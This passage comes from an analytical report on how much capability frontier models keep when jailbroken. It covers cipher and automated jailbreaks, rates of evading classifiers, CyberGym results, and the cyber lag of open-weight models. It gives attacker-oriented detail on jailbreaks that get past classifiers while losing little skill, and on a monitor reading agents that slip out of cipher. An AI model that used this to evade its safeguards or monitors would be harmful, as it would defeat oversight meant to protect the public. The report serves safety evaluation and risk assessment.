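Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning comes from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. Across all the models, jailbreaks also reduced performance more on GPQA, which needs a lot of reasoning, than on a biology test that mostly needs recall (21.8% against 12.0%). This is weak evidence, because the five benchmarks differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that exploit development, which takes many steps of reasoning, would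 suffer as little as factual recall.

### Why some jailbreaks cost more than others

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use a cipher, which the model must decode before answering. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in a review of GPQA transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). A few ciphers still reduced every model's performance substantially. Jailbreaks based on role-play or inserted instructions generally reduced performance by less than 10% on every model more capable than Haiku 4.5.

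This may explain why the two studies disagree about stronger models. Decoding improves from one model to the next. But the attacks that reduced performance most in the 2025 study used another AI model to rewrite the prompt, and if the rewriting garbles a question, even an excellent model can't recover the missing information. Neither study tested this explanation.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss of skill across them is also not the loss an attacker should expect. An attacker would choose a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and reduces the model's skill the least. Zhu and colleagues looked for such jailbreaks by testing 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had these classifiers. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point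 Jailbreaking, an automated attack by AISI's Xander Davies and colleagues, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy more.

Developers can't count on safeguards to force attackers into using jailbreaks that ruin the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, developers' arguments that a model is safe to release, not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of skill.

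Their own preliminary test of longer work was less worrying. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced performance much more here, which the researchers attribute to its text interfering with the task instructions.

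The 40% figure might overstate how much performance a skilled attacker would lose, since the researchers adapted jailbreaks made for single questions and may not have found the best way to do so. It could also understate the loss for an attacker who needs to stay hidden, because the agents were supposed to work in cipher but often lapsed into plain text, which a monitor could have read.

### Direct evidence from cyber tasks

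Serious hacking resembles the agent test more than a quiz, so the GPT-5.6 results are more useful. OpenAI reports that AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public offensive-security benchmarks. It doesn't name the benchmarks or give scores, so the jailbreaks could have lowered scores by several percent or not at all.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks on which the model can make hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a relative drop of about 0.7%. Even with 1,000 tasks, chance would typically move each score by about a percentage point, so the difference is not a measurable loss of skill.

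OpenAI's result is consistent with the 40% loss in the biology test. OpenAI reported the result for its best jailbreak, while the 40% is an average over nine jailbreaks, some of which made the agent work in cipher. The least damaging of those nine caused a 1.7% loss, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

This jailbreak preserved the model's skill but did not get past the safeguards. Its best score with blocking on was 10.0%, about an eighth of the jailbroken model's score with blocking off. Without the jailbreak, Sol scored 83.6%, so it could have refused at most 16.4% of the tasks, assuming that blocking was off in that run too. On these tasks, the jailbreak therefore mainly had to get past the monitor rather than the model's refusal training.

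These results apply to universal jailbreaks. OpenAI expects the model to perform worse if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for every turn. The results also come from a single model, so a jailbreak that left Sol's skill intact could still greatly reduce a weaker model's. CAISI saw something like this in GLM-5.2, whose answers tended to become less detailed under the most effective jailbreak.

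A tester could compare how much skill several models retain by running the same jailbreak on each with blocking turned off and scoring the finished exploits. Nikolić and colleagues suggested cybersecurity as a good field for such tests because it has harmful tasks that testers can grade reliably.

### What open-weight models can already do

A jailbroken model's retained skill is less useful to an attacker who can get the same skill from another model without a jailbreak. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative because their users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

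The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some doable by a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them.

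The open-weight models are also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time.

A jailbreak adds less as open-weight models catch up. The stronger model in the opening example gives useful results on 56% of tasks when jailbroken. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 20% of the same tasks and never refuses once its safeguards are removed. The jailbreak then adds 36 percentage points. If open-weight models improve steadily and reach the stronger model's 70% in six months, they pass 56% after a little over four months. From then on, the attacker gets more from the open-weight model, even though it is still less skilled, because the jailbroken model refuses a fifth of the tasks.

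A lag in months can hide large differences on particular tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32% for progress toward working exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a closed model would still have given an attacker something Kimi K3 could not.

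Newer estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its parameters in November, five months after. The two models performed comparably on three new cyber ranges with stronger defenses than earlier ones.

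In June, officials reportedly feared that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public Mythos-level skill. By November, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on those three ranges. A jailbreak that unlocked the same skill in Fable 5 would therefore have helped an attacker much less in November than in June, at least for attacks like the ones AISI simulated.

Closed models have improved too. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A jailbreak that got past Astra's safeguards and preserved that skill could give an attacker far more capability than one that did the same on Sol.
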